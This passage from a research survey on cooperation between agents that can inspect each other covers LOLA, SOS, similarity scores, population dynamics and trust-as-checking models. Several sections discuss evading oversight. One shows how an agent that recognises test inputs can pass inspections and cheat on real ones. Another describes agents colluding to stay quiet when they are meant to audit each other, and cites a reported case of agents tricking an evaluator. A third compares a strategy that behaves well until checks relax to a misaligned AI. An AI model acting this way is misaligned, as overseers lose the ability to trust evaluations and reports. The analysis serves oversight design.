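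Suppose both agents mirror what they predict, so that c = 1 and d = 0. Agent A (subscript 1) acts on its default with probability 1 − p₁. Otherwise it predicts B (subscript 2), which acts on its own default with probability 1 − p₂ and otherwise predicts A, and so on. The overall probability that A cooperates is

x₁ = (1 − p₁)v₁ + p₁(1 − p₂)v₂ + p₁p₂(1 − p₁)v₁ + p₁p₂p₁(1 − p₂)v₂ + …

From the third term on, each term is p₁p₂ times the one two places before it, so the series sums to

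x₁ = [(1 − p₁)v₁ + p₁(1 − p₂)v₂] / (1 − p₁p₂).

Say both agents predict 90% of the time, A's default is to cooperate, and B's is to defect. Then x₁ = 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and x₂ = 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47. The two agents behave almost alike despite their opposite defaults, but A cooperates slightly more often because a chain that starts with A is slightly more likely to end with A.

Hutter's general formula has the same form, with matrices for how each agent responds. With two actions there is a shorter route. A's prediction is a fresh run of B, which cooperates with probability x₂, so

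x₁ = (1 − p₁)v₁ + p₁[d₁ + (c₁ − d₁)x₂],

and a matching equation holds for x₂. The quantity p₁(c₁ − d₁) is A's responsiveness, meaning how much A's cooperation changes for each unit of change in B's.

### Why naive learners stop cooperating

Hutter set T at 40, R at 30, P at 10 and S at 0. With these payoffs, cooperating always costs an agent 10 and gives the other 30, so A expects

10 + 30x₂ − 10x₁.

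If A cooperates more, B's cooperation rises in proportion to B's responsiveness. Cooperating more therefore pays A only if B's responsiveness is above 1/3.

Each run lasted 1,000 learning steps, and Hutter repeated each experiment 100 times. In most experiments the four probabilities started near 50%, so the agents at first hardly responded to their predictions. Naive learners, which follow their own reward gradient and treat the other agent as fixed, learned to defect every time.

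Naive learners also fail to sustain cooperation when they start with it. Hutter started both agents near ε-grounded FairBot, with p, v and c at about 95% and d at about 5%. Two naive learners cooperated well at first, but their cooperation began to break down after a few hundred steps.

The equations show why. Two agents with these starting policies cooperate about 66% of the time and earn about 23 each, because a chance defection anywhere in a chain of predictions tends to spread along it. If A cooperates unconditionally, B cooperates 95% of the time and A earns 28.5. A naive learner therefore drifts towards cooperating without inspecting the other agent. But B had reason to cooperate only because A was responsive. Once A's responsiveness falls below 1/3, B does better by defecting.

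More generally, as long as B's parameters are fixed, A's payoff depends on A's parameters only through x₁, its overall rate of cooperation. If A carefully mirrors B, it gets the same payoff as if it cooperated at random with the same x₁. A naive learner therefore gains nothing from responsiveness itself, which raises its payoff only later, by changing what B learns.

### Learning that takes the other's learning into account

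An opponent-aware learner counts that later effect. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method of this kind, known as LOLA. Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be A's expected payoff when the two agents have parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and let ∇₁ and ∇₂ be gradients with respect to A's and B's parameters. A naive learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner assumes that B is about to take a naive learning step at rate η, and changes θ₁ to raise

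V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)).

A's parameters appear in this expression twice, once directly and once inside B's step. For small η, its gradient is approximately

∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₂)(∇₂∇₁V₁) + η(∇₂V₁)(∇₁∇₂V₂).

The first term is the naive gradient. The second anticipates B's step by adjusting A's gradient for where B will be afterwards. The third shapes B's step by multiplying the effect of A's parameters on the direction of that step by the effect of a change in B's parameters on A's objective. Foerster and colleagues left out the second term, while Hutter kept it and mostly used the exact gradient instead of this approximation.

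Hutter illustrates shaping with a bargaining game. A proposer has $10 and offers either a fair $5 or an unfair $2. The responder always accepts $5 and accepts $2 with probability *a*. If the offer is fair with probability *f*, the proposer expects 5*f* + 8(1 − *f*)*a* and the responder expects 5*f* + 2(1 − *f*)*a*. A naive responder always learns to accept more often, since $2 is better than nothing. Suppose *a* and *f* are both 0.5 and the learners adjust them directly. The responder's naive term is then 1, its anticipating term is −2η and its shaping term is −32η. With η = 0.1, the three terms add up to −2.4, so a LOLA responder learns to refuse unfair offers more often, which pushes the proposer towards fair ones.

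When two LOLA learners meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA inconsistent for this reason. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, showed how much harm such an assumption can do, using a game in which two riders face opposite ways on a tandem. Their efforts, *x* and *y*, should roughly cancel out, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. In Hutter's version, the payoffs are −(*x* + *y*)² + 2*x* and −(*x* + *y*)² + 2*y*. Naive learners settle where *x* + *y* = 1. Each LOLA rider pushes harder and expects the other to give way, which Letcher and colleagues call arrogant. With η = 0.1, LOLA riders settle where *x* + *y* is about 1.31, and their combined payoff is about −0.82, compared with 0 for naive learners.

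Their remedy is Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which multiplies the shaping term by a factor between 0 and 1 and recalculates that factor at every step. The factor must be small enough that the step does not go against the direction given by the naive and anticipating terms, and it must shrink towards zero as the naive gradient does. Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to stable resting points of naive learning if it starts close enough and takes small enough steps. However, Hutter found that a LOLA rider exploits an SOS rider, which makes the choice of algorithm itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both riders would be better off if both used SOS, but each does better with LOLA whatever the other uses.

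### What opponent-aware learners did

LOLA and SOS both reached mutual cooperation in Hutter's Prisoner's Dilemma. How reliably they did so depended on η, the learning rate each agent assumed for the other, relative to δ, the rate at which both actually learned. When η was far below δ, the agents behaved like naive learners and defected. When η was about three times δ, nearly every run ended in mutual cooperation, and two LOLA learners averaged 29.8 out of a possible 30. At thirty times δ, the average fell to 23.9, probably because the other agent's current gradient is a poor predictor of its parameters many steps later.

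A learner gained no clear advantage from having a higher η than its partner, so two firms would have little reason to keep raising η. Each would do well to choose an η of about 3δ, whatever the other chose.

The agents did not settle on exact copies of ε-grounded FairBot. When η equaled δ, both nearly always cooperated if they predicted cooperation, but one often defected when it acted without predicting. The other often acted without predicting, and often cooperated even when it predicted defection. The first earned slightly more, 29.2 against 28.7, and small differences in the starting parameters determined which agent took which role. Payoffs kept fluctuating, which Hutter takes as a sign that the agents were still trying to exploit each other.

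The same methods did much worse in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves (cooperates) or goes straight (defects). Hutter lowered P to −30 and left the other payoffs alone, so the best reply to a driver who goes straight is to swerve. When two naive learners play, one ends up always swerving and scores 0, while the other always goes straight and scores 40. A learner can get the 40 by becoming less responsive. An SOS learner with η = 3 stopped predicting and went straight, and its opponent, with η = 1, learned to swerve and scored 0. Being easy to read helped the aggressive driver because its threat was credible.

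At some intermediate values of η, two LOLA learners most often both swerved, but two SOS learners never did better than naive ones. The worst results came when Hutter replaced the exact gradients with the approximations from the original papers and set η high. Both drivers then went straight because each anticipated that the other would swerve. The safeguard in SOS did not prevent this because it compares each step with a direction that already includes the mistaken anticipation.

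Hutter found that transparent naive learners do not converge to cooperative equilibria, but that LOLA and SOS learners do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* reports the LOLA and SOS result, but other later work sometimes reports only the naive learners' failures. For example, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, cite Hutter as showing that transparent reinforcement learning agents do not converge to cooperative equilibria.

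### When the rules fix the response

Naive learners can learn to cooperate if they are unable to unlearn their responsiveness. In *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026), each player chooses a single number θ between −5 and 5, and player 1 cooperates with probability

σ(θ₁ + γθ₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Player 2's probability is the same with the subscripts exchanged. The coupling γ determines how much each player's conduct depends on the other's parameter. It is part of the rules, so the players can't change it. If γ is 0, nobody reads anybody.

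Suppose both parameters start at 0, where both players cooperate half the time and σ has a slope of 1/4. A small increase *h* in θ₁ raises player 1's own cooperation by *h*/4 and player 2's by γ*h*/4. Player 1's payoff changes at the rate ½(R + S − T − P) with its own cooperation, which is a loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and at the rate ½(R + T − S − P) with player 2's, which is a gain. The total effect is

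(*h*/8)[(R + S − T − P) + γ(R + T − S − P)],

which is positive exactly when γ exceeds

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

Hutter's payoffs give γ* = 20/60 = 1/3. This equals the responsiveness needed to make cooperation worthwhile in Hutter's own model, because both are the ratio of the 10 an agent loses by cooperating to the 30 it gains when the other cooperates. With the purchasing payoffs, γ* is 1/2, which is also how often ε-grounded FairBot has to look at its partner to make cooperating with it worthwhile.

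Todorov and colleagues tested the threshold with naive learners in four games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, for which γ* is 3/7. In each game, they tried 100 values of γ with 20 random starts per value. The learners switched to cooperation very close to the predicted threshold.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold also rises as the players become more cooperative, from 1/4 when both nearly always defect to 2/3 when both nearly always cooperate. A coupling strong enough to start cooperation may therefore be too weak to complete it. With Hutter's payoffs or the purchasing payoffs, the threshold stays the same, because the amount a player loses by cooperating does not depend on what the other player does.

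Even when learning leads to full cooperation, the result may not be an equilibrium. With γ = 0.7 and both parameters at 5, each player gets about 3, and neither gains by lowering its parameter slightly. But if player 1 lowers its parameter to −4.5, it cooperates only 27% of the time while player 2 still cooperates 86% of the time, and player 1 gets about 3.95. A learner that moves in small steps would not find this deviation, but a firm that searched the whole range would. With γ = 1.5, Todorov and colleagues found no profitable deviation.

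The players then also learned how to respond to each other's parameters. Player 1's probability of cooperating becomes σ(αθ₁ + βθ₂ + *n*), where α and β are learnable and *n* is the output of a small neural network. The network has no first-order effect at the starting point but can affect behaviour elsewhere. The condition for cooperation is now β/α > γ*. From a warm start, with α = 1 and β = 1.5, the players reached the same high joint payoff as players with a fixed response. From a cold start, with α and β both at zero, they did not reliably learn to cooperate.

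At a cold start, neither player's conduct depends on the other's parameter, so cooperating only lowers a player's own payoff. A player that starts responding to its partner gains nothing until the partner learns to take advantage of that response. At a warm start, the players already respond to each other, so cooperating raises a player's payoff from the first step.

Hutter's results suggest that naive learners should eventually unlearn such a response. It probably persisted through each 1,000-step run for two reasons. The players adjusted α, β and the network twenty times more slowly than θ. Also, once both players cooperate nearly all the time, σ is almost flat, so the gradient that would undo the response is tiny.

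### Learners that see only a similarity score

These models have very few parameters. Real policies may have millions, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) argues that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation and that the weights are hard to interpret. Networks with identical behaviour can have very different weights. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) uses test networks with only 1,218 weights, some of which compute a known policy with the internal units reordered, rescaled and padded to hide its structure.

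In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each agent sees a single noisy number that indicates how different the two policies are. The simplest such agent cooperates if the number is at or below a threshold. Suppose the number is the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If A lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so A cooperates 80% of the time and B 90%.

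If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by G, A gains 0.2 and loses 0.1G by lowering the threshold. This benefits A only if G is less than 2. In the purchasing deal G is exactly 2, so mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium, but it would not be if G were any smaller. This is the coupling condition again, because B's reaction is half the size of A's change and γ* here is 1/G.

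The paper proves that a similarity score can sustain essentially the same outcomes as full access to the programs, if the difference between programs is measured suitably. Under some further conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players the same payoff, so two firms would have less to argue about when choosing an equilibrium. But the score has to reflect how the policies behave, because defectors could also carry a label that is open to any program.

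The researchers built a harder Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating takes skill, to test whether networks could learn such policies. Each network has about 9,000 parameters and produces three numbers for each input. Its payoff depends on how close its outputs are to a "defect" function and how close the other network's outputs are to a "cooperate" function. Each network receives −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. The difference score is the average distance between the two networks' outputs on a set of test inputs, plus noise.

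The networks took turns improving against each other, each treating the other as fixed. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, at least one player ended below −5, and the average payoff was −5.26. A policy that cooperates only with similar policies is the best reply to itself, but the best reply to almost any other policy is to defect. A random network is also unlikely to produce the "cooperate" function, let alone produce it only when the score is low.

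The remedy was a short period of pretraining called CCDR, for "cooperate against copies and defect against random". Each network first learned, on its own, to maximise the sum of its payoffs against an exact copy of itself and randomly generated networks. Cooperating gives a higher payoff against a copy, because any change in the network also changes its partner, while defecting gives a higher payoff against a random network. All 28 pairs of pretrained networks started out cooperating at low difference scores and defecting at high ones.

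After further training against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs were still partly cooperating. The average payoff was −2.77, and the two players in a pair usually received almost the same amount. The networks had cooperated almost fully after pretraining, but they quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. The researchers warn that learning to distinguish copies from random networks may not teach an agent to recognise a trained defector, which could look much more like a cooperator than a random network does.

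LOLA sometimes found similar policies without pretraining, but less reliably than in Hutter's four-parameter game. The researchers tried 128 combinations of settings and ran the best one 20 more times. Twelve of those runs ended in partial cooperation, and cooperation lasted throughout the final 5,000 of 30,000 steps in only five of the twelve.

Someone also has to calculate the score. The paper assumes a trusted mediator does this, so the chain of inspection ends with an inspector that nobody inspects. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) looked at how much the origin of the score affects the choices of language models, which received the score in their instructions and did no further learning. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, six of nine models always defected at a stated similarity of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level.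 Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and stopped cooperating at higher scores.

The basis for the score made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku responded even to scores that were random noise. When the models judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated the similarity as high. Anyone who could influence the score, or write reasoning that looked familiar, might therefore be able to exploit a model that cooperates based on similarity.

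### What the learners could see

The three studies of learning make different assumptions about what agents see and what they can change.

| Study | What an agent sees when it acts | What learning can change | What naive learners do from an ordinary start | What produces cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter | A predicted action of the other agent | Whether it predicts and how it responds | Defect | Opponent-aware learning |
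| Todorov and colleagues | The other agent's parameter | Its own parameter, and in some runs its response | Cooperate if the fixed coupling is above γ* | A strong coupling in the rules, or a warm start |
| *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* | One noisy difference score | A whole neural network | Defect | Pretraining |

These learners all have much more information while they learn than when they act. Even the agents that see only a difference score learn by calculating how each change in their own parameters would affect their payoff against the other agent's current policy. None of them has to estimate this from the results of individual deals, as an ordinary reinforcement learner would. A LOLA learner also needs the other agent's payoffs and a reasonable guess at that agent's learning rate.

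Some methods work without reading the other agent's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested a version of LOLA that estimates gradients from play and infers the other agent's parameters from its behaviour. It still learned to cooperate, but in games with many rounds, where agents can observe each other's conduct. In *Best Response Shaping* (2024), Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues train an agent against a "detective" that learns the best reply to it by querying what it would do in particular situations. Such querying is closer than reading parameters to how a firm could inspect a large network it did not build.

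The naive learners already had exact gradients, so better access alone would not have helped them. They fail because responding to another agent benefits a learner only if that agent is already responding, or can learn to. When two agents ignore each other, neither has a reason to change, even though both would gain if they changed together. LOLA gives a learner a reason to respond first by taking into account its effect on its partner's next step. A fixed coupling or a warm start avoids the problem by supplying the response in advance, and CCDR avoids it by training each network with a partner that changes whenever the network does.

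In the purchasing case, the two firms would have to supply one of these remedies themselves. They would also have to inspect the agents again after any further training, because both Hutter's naive learners and the pretrained networks lost some of the cooperation they started with.

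## Population models of how much checking and cooperation survive

Cooperation can spread or die out even if no agent adjusts its own parameters. When many firms use purchasing agents, some will drop a program that earns little and copy one that earns more. Population models track the share of agents running each program. Inspection often creates several equilibria, some cooperative and some not, and these models show which equilibrium the population reaches through copying.

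The standard model is replicator dynamics, in which agents meet at random. If xᵢ is the share of the population that runs program i, fᵢ is that program's average payoff, and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

A program's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. The change is also proportional to the share, because a program with few users gives others few chances to copy it.

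Duclaux and colleagues used this equation with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. If a share x of the population always cooperates and the rest always defect, cooperators earn 3x − 1 and defectors earn 3x, so x falls at the rate x(1 − x) until no cooperators remain. If the cooperators are replaced with DupocBot, which cooperates only if it proves that the other program will cooperate, DupocBots earn 2x and defectors earn 0, so x rises at the rate 2x²(1 − x). DupocBot takes over from any starting share, but it spreads slowly at first because it earns something only when it meets another DupocBot. Doubling from 0.1% of the population takes more than 80 times as long as doubling from 10%.

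### Eight programs that can read each other

The main experiments used a library of eight programs. CooperateBot always cooperates, and DefectBot always defects. DupocBot and its opposite, CupodBot, search for proofs. The other four simulate their opponent against CooperateBot, DefectBot, or both. For example, TitForTatBot does whatever its opponent does to CooperateBot, while OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.

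When these programs have full access to each other's code, there are three groups of equilibria. In the first, every program cooperates and earns 2. In the second, every program defects and earns 0. The third is a single mixture of CooperateBot, OBot and another simulating program, EBot, in which both sides cooperate in 11 of every 18 encounters and the average payoff is 1.5.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, DupocBot makes up at least one ninth of the population. CooperateBot can make up at most two thirds, because DefectBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot and would otherwise average more than 2. If CooperateBot makes up two thirds, TitForTatBot can make up at most two ninths, because OBot earns 3 from each TitForTatBot and 2 from each CooperateBot and would otherwise do better than everyone else. The last ninth has to be DupocBot, which no program in the library exploits.

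Duclaux and colleagues started 1,000 populations from random mixtures of the eight programs, and all 1,000 reached full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every one. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot also survived in 955 of them, because all three programs earn the same when everyone cooperates.

This depends somewhat on which programs are in the library. Adding two "troll" programs reduced the share that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. One of the trolls cooperates with every program except DupocBot, so DefectBot earns 3 from it while DupocBot earns nothing. Adding two more proof-based programs brought the share back to 100%.

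It also depends on the open question of how long a proof must be to show that a search failed. Two of the simulating programs cooperate with DupocBot only because DupocBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails. The main results assume that DupocBot cannot prove this failure within its own budget, so it defects against both programs. If it can, both pairs cooperate, and 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. The remaining 41 populations were still defecting at the end of very long runs, with DupocBot rare and growing slowly.

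### Acting on a belief about the other program

To model partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. A belief is a list of probabilities, one for each program in the library. A transparency map sets the belief an agent receives for each program its opponent might be running. Transparency is full if the map always puts probability 1 on the true program, and the agent learns nothing about its opponent if the map gives the same belief whichever program the opponent runs.

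A program works out which of its possible opponents it would cooperate with, adds up the probabilities it assigns to them, and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level. Suppose a DupocBot assigns probability 0.7 to facing another DupocBot and 0.3 to facing DefectBot. It cooperates if its caution level is 0.6 and defects if the level is 0.8. The less cautious version loses the guarantee that nobody can exploit it, because its opponent may be DefectBot.

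### Deviations that the inspector cannot see

Some kinds of inspection make no difference, however much they reveal. An agent has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it runs and whatever it sees of the other agent, it could switch to a program that takes any action it likes and that the other agent can't distinguish from the original. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both agents have undetectable deviations, program equilibria in which neither agent randomises its choice of program have the same possible outcomes as they would without inspection.

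1. Take any such equilibrium, and call the resulting actions *a* for agent A and *b* for agent B.
2. Let *x* be A's best action when B plays *b*. By assumption, A's firm could submit a different program that looks the same to B and plays *x*.
3. B's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*. The switch therefore gives A's firm the payoff of *x* against *b*.
4. In an equilibrium no switch is profitable, so *a* must already be a best reply to *b*. The same argument shows that *b* is a best reply to *a*, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium of the original game.
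5. Conversely, any Nash equilibrium of the original game remains available, because both firms can submit programs that ignore what they see and always play their part.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection.

Suppose, for example, that A's firm tests B by asking it to vet 50 suppliers whose true records the firm already has. B's firm can submit a program that vets those 50 honestly and fakes every other report. The test results stay perfect, so A cannot make its own conduct depend on what B will do in the real deal. More test cases would not help if B could still recognise them. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters cheating only if the agent cannot tell test inputs from real ones, and they connect this to AI systems that notice when someone is evaluating them.

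The theorem also suggests a remedy. The deviation has to be a program the firm can submit, so a rule excluding programs that treat listed inputs specially would restore some of the value of testing. Enforcing that rule would probably require reading the code.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

The experiments varied how much the beliefs reveal. Each belief gives most weight to the true program and some to programs that resemble it. One family of maps measures resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently. The other compares the structure of their source code. To put both on one scale, Duclaux and colleagues define a transparency level, from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, a level of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three.

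At each caution level, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium at a threshold and stays one at every higher transparency level.

| Caution level | Threshold with behavioural signals | Threshold with signals from source code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. At caution 0.8 with behavioural signals, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at transparency 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations almost always end in mutual defection. The exceptions are a few narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where four programs displace one another in endless cycles and both sides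 cooperate about a fifth of the time.

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate, because a vague belief spreads probability over opponents they would not cooperate with. With no information, DupocBot gives each of the eight programs a probability of 1/8. It would cooperate with only three of them, for a total probability of 0.375, so it defects at every caution level in the table. At caution 1, a program must be certain before it cooperates, which requires full transparency.

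The exact thresholds probably don't apply to other agents, because they depend on this library and on the assumption that a program cannot prove within its budget that another search of the same size fails. If a program can prove this, full cooperation still arises at high transparency, but at high caution levels it also arises in separate ranges of low transparency.

The results also depend on how these programs use their beliefs. Whenever transparency is above zero, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so an agent that knew this mapping could work out exactly which opponent it faced. The programs in the library only add up probabilities, so a more sophisticated agent might cooperate at much lower levels of transparency.

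### When the cooperation is collusion

In the purchasing deal, the firms want their agents to cooperate. If the agents are instead supposed to report each other's mistakes, cooperating means keeping quiet, and oversight fails at the same thresholds. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat what agents can learn about each other as something for the designer of an oversight system to control. They cite August 2026 reports of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others.

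Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) note in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that public prices and bids make corruption harder but can make collusion easier, because cartel members need to see whether the others are keeping to the agreement. Bidders in an open auction can signal to each other and punish a defector at once, whereas sealed bids let a member undercut the cartel without immediate detection. When the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling price rises through public announcements, it made them stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices rather than fining them.

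Another approach is to reward whoever reports first. The truck maker MAN revealed a cartel to the European Commission and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents, with immunity for the first to hand over its logs and smaller benefits for later ones. This should work best on agents that know little about each other. If an agent plans to report a DupocBot, the DupocBot will see this in the agent's program and report the agent too, so the agent never collects the reward for reporting alone. To stop two DupocBots from colluding, the designer would have to make mutual reporting more rewarding than mutual silence.

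The argument for openness is that secrecy also prevents cooperation that people want. Hammond and colleagues list miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three ways in which multi-agent systems fail, and they count unequal information among the risk factors. Below the thresholds, two purchasing agents would fake their reports even though each could have gained from honest vetting.

So openness between agents is best when their cooperation harms nobody else, but it should be limited when their job is to check each other. The same two agents may well trade information at one time and audit each other at another. The two policies can be combined if an overseer can see both agents while they see little of each other. However, Idowu and colleagues warn that telling useful cooperation from collusion depends on context and that current detection methods do it poorly.

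Limits also have to be strict to work. At caution 0.5, agents can cooperate fully even when signals leave as much uncertainty as a choice among six or seven of the eight programs, and the designer may not know how cautious the agents are. Two agents built on the same model may start with more information than such signals provide. The Cooperative AI Foundation would like to fund research on how similarity, communication and the number of agents affect collusion.

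### Trust as less frequent checking

The programs in the library get their information for free. If each check lowers an agent's payoff, the agent also has to decide when to stop checking. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, modelled trust as this decision in a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts 50 rounds on average. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 per round, exploiting a cooperator earns 2, being exploited earns −1, and mutual defection earns 0. Finding out what the partner did reduces a player's payoff by 0.25.

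Five strategies compete. Two never check, because they always cooperate or always defect. Tit for tat checks every round. The trusting strategy, TUC, begins as tit for tat, but after three cooperative rounds it cooperates automatically and checks only a quarter of the time. If a check reveals a defection, it returns to tit for tat permanently. The last strategy, TUD, exploits TUC by cooperating until TUC stops checking every round and defecting from then on.

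Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, tit for tat spends 12.5 on checking and keeps 37.5. Two TUC players spend about 4 each and keep 46. Whether TUD can profit depends on how often TUC still checks. The payoff formulas give these totals for 50 rounds:

| Chance that TUC checks once it trusts | TUC's payoff with another TUC | TUD's payoff against TUC |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46 | 10 |
| 4% | 49 | 45 |
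| 1% | 49 | 78 |

When TUC checks 25% of the time, it discovers the betrayal after about four rounds, and TUD earns nothing for the rest of the game. When TUC checks 1% of the time, the betrayal usually lasts until the end of the game. Reducing the checks from 25% to 1% saves TUC less than 3 points and makes exploiting it profitable.

Han and colleagues simulated 100 agents that tend to copy others with higher payoffs and occasionally try a random strategy. TUC was the most common strategy when each check reduced the checker's payoff by up to about 0.3. Above that, the population mostly defected, although including the two trust-based strategies raised the overall rate of cooperation. Trust reduced cooperation when checks lowered payoffs only slightly and TUC rarely used them, because TUD then spread, whereas tit for tat would have kept agents cooperating with little loss of payoff.

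TUC also did badly in short games with high stakes. When games lasted 20 rounds on average and all the payoffs except the checking cost were 1,000 times larger, TUC almost vanished and TUD was by far the most common strategy. A single successful betrayal was worth more than the remaining rounds could make up for. In longer games, TUC did well even at high stakes.

The model assumes that TUD knows exactly when TUC will relax, which is the worst case for TUC. Han and colleagues therefore advise a trusting agent not to reveal its threshold. In the inspection game, by contrast, an inspector gains by publicly committing to an inspection rate. That rate never falls, so a cheat gains nothing by waiting. An inspector can safely reveal a rate that is high enough to deter cheating, but not when it will drop below that rate.

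*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to other games and to agents that make mistakes. TUC was common in all of them but did not always increase cooperation. It helped most where the temptation to defect was strong and made little difference in the Stag Hunt, a game in which the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, because unconditional cooperators take over once cooperation is established.

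Mistakes make trust more valuable. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates and cooperation breaks down. TUC overlooks any mistake in a round it doesn't check. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, TUC increased cooperation most when agents took the wrong action 2% to 3% of the time. Catching every defection can therefore be worse than missing some, if the inspector punishes accidents as harshly as betrayals.

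Perret and colleagues compare TUD to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight and then pursues goals of its own. The comparison is apt, but TUC's success in these simulations depends on conditions that may not hold for such a system. TUC survives because a caught TUD loses many future rounds of cooperation. A system that could do all the damage it wanted in one round would lose nothing by being caught afterwards. The simulations also fix TUC's threshold and checking rate in advance, so they do not show whether a population would keep checking often enough if both could evolve.

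### Users who check and developers who may cut corners

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the two sides different roles. Developers release either safe or unsafe AI systems, and users decide whether to adopt them and how often to check them. Users who always adopt or never adopt do not check. Tit-for-tat users adopt at first and stop if the system proves unsafe. The TUA strategy is the equivalent of TUC. DtG users do the reverse, checking less after three unsafe outcomes in a row.

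Each population follows its own replicator equation, with payoffs that depend on the other population. Three simple outcomes can be stable. If unsafe systems harm users, it is stable for developers to release unsafe systems and for nobody to adopt them. If unsafe systems still benefit users somewhat and the penalty for releasing them is smaller than the cost of making them safe, it is stable for everyone to adopt unsafe systems. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, it is stable for everyone to adopt safe systems.

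Users who check can give developers a reason to build safely even when the penalty alone is too small to do so. In the main simulations, each interaction lasts ten rounds. Adoption gives a developer a payoff of 4 per round, minus 0.5 if the system is safe or a penalty of 0.1 if it is unsafe. A safe developer therefore earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from users who always adopt, but an average of only 0.39 from users who check, because those users leave after the first round. If every user at least tries the system, developers earn more by being safe as long as more than about 11% of users check.

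No individual user has a reason to be in that 11%. When all developers are safe, checking only costs money, so users who always adopt become more common until developers profit from cutting corners again. Hutter's naive learners similarly stopped responding to each other. At a checking cost of 0.1, enough users stayed vigilant for all developers to become safe. At 0.5, the population cycled between safe and unsafe periods. At 1, it ended up with unsafe systems that nobody adopted. At that cost, a tit-for-tat user facing an unsafe system loses an average of 1.08 per round, mostly on checking, while a user who adopts it without checking loses 0.8.

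Bashir and colleagues then replaced copying with reinforcement learning. One hundred users and 100 developers each ran Q-learning, met at random and learned only from their own rewards. Each action was a complete strategy for the ten rounds, so these learners did compare whole policies, though only from a short list. At a learning rate of 0.05, with a random choice 1% of the time, most developers remained safe at checking costs up to about 1. A small group of TUA users persisted because their checking costs were only slightly higher than those of users who never check, and this group was enough to deter most developers from unsafe behavior. At a cost of 1.5, more developers became unsafe, and at 2, cooperation collapsed.

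More exploration made safety last longer. When learners chose at random 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe when checking cost 2. Random choices alone put about 6% of users on the three checking strategies, more than half the share needed to deter developers from being unsafe. Faster learning had the opposite effect, because users found out sooner that they could save money by not checking. With a learning rate of 0.2 and random choices 0.1% of the time, all developers were unsafe when checking cost 1.

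These results probably favour trust too much, because no developer in the model behaves like TUD. Each developer is either safe or unsafe for all ten rounds, so none can build a record of safe releases and then cut corners once its users have stopped checking.

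## Experiments with language models that read each other's programs

Researchers wrote the programs in the population models by hand. A language model can write such a program, read its opponent's, and revise its own in response. Most learned policies don't allow this because they consist of a neural network's parameters. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* points out that a network that takes another network's parameters as input has to be larger than that network, which must then grow to read the first. A policy written in source code may need only a few dozen lines, and language models learn to read and write code during training.

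Earlier programs had mostly failed to analyse one another. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, but the top three did not use it and played at random.

### Predicting what a strategy will do

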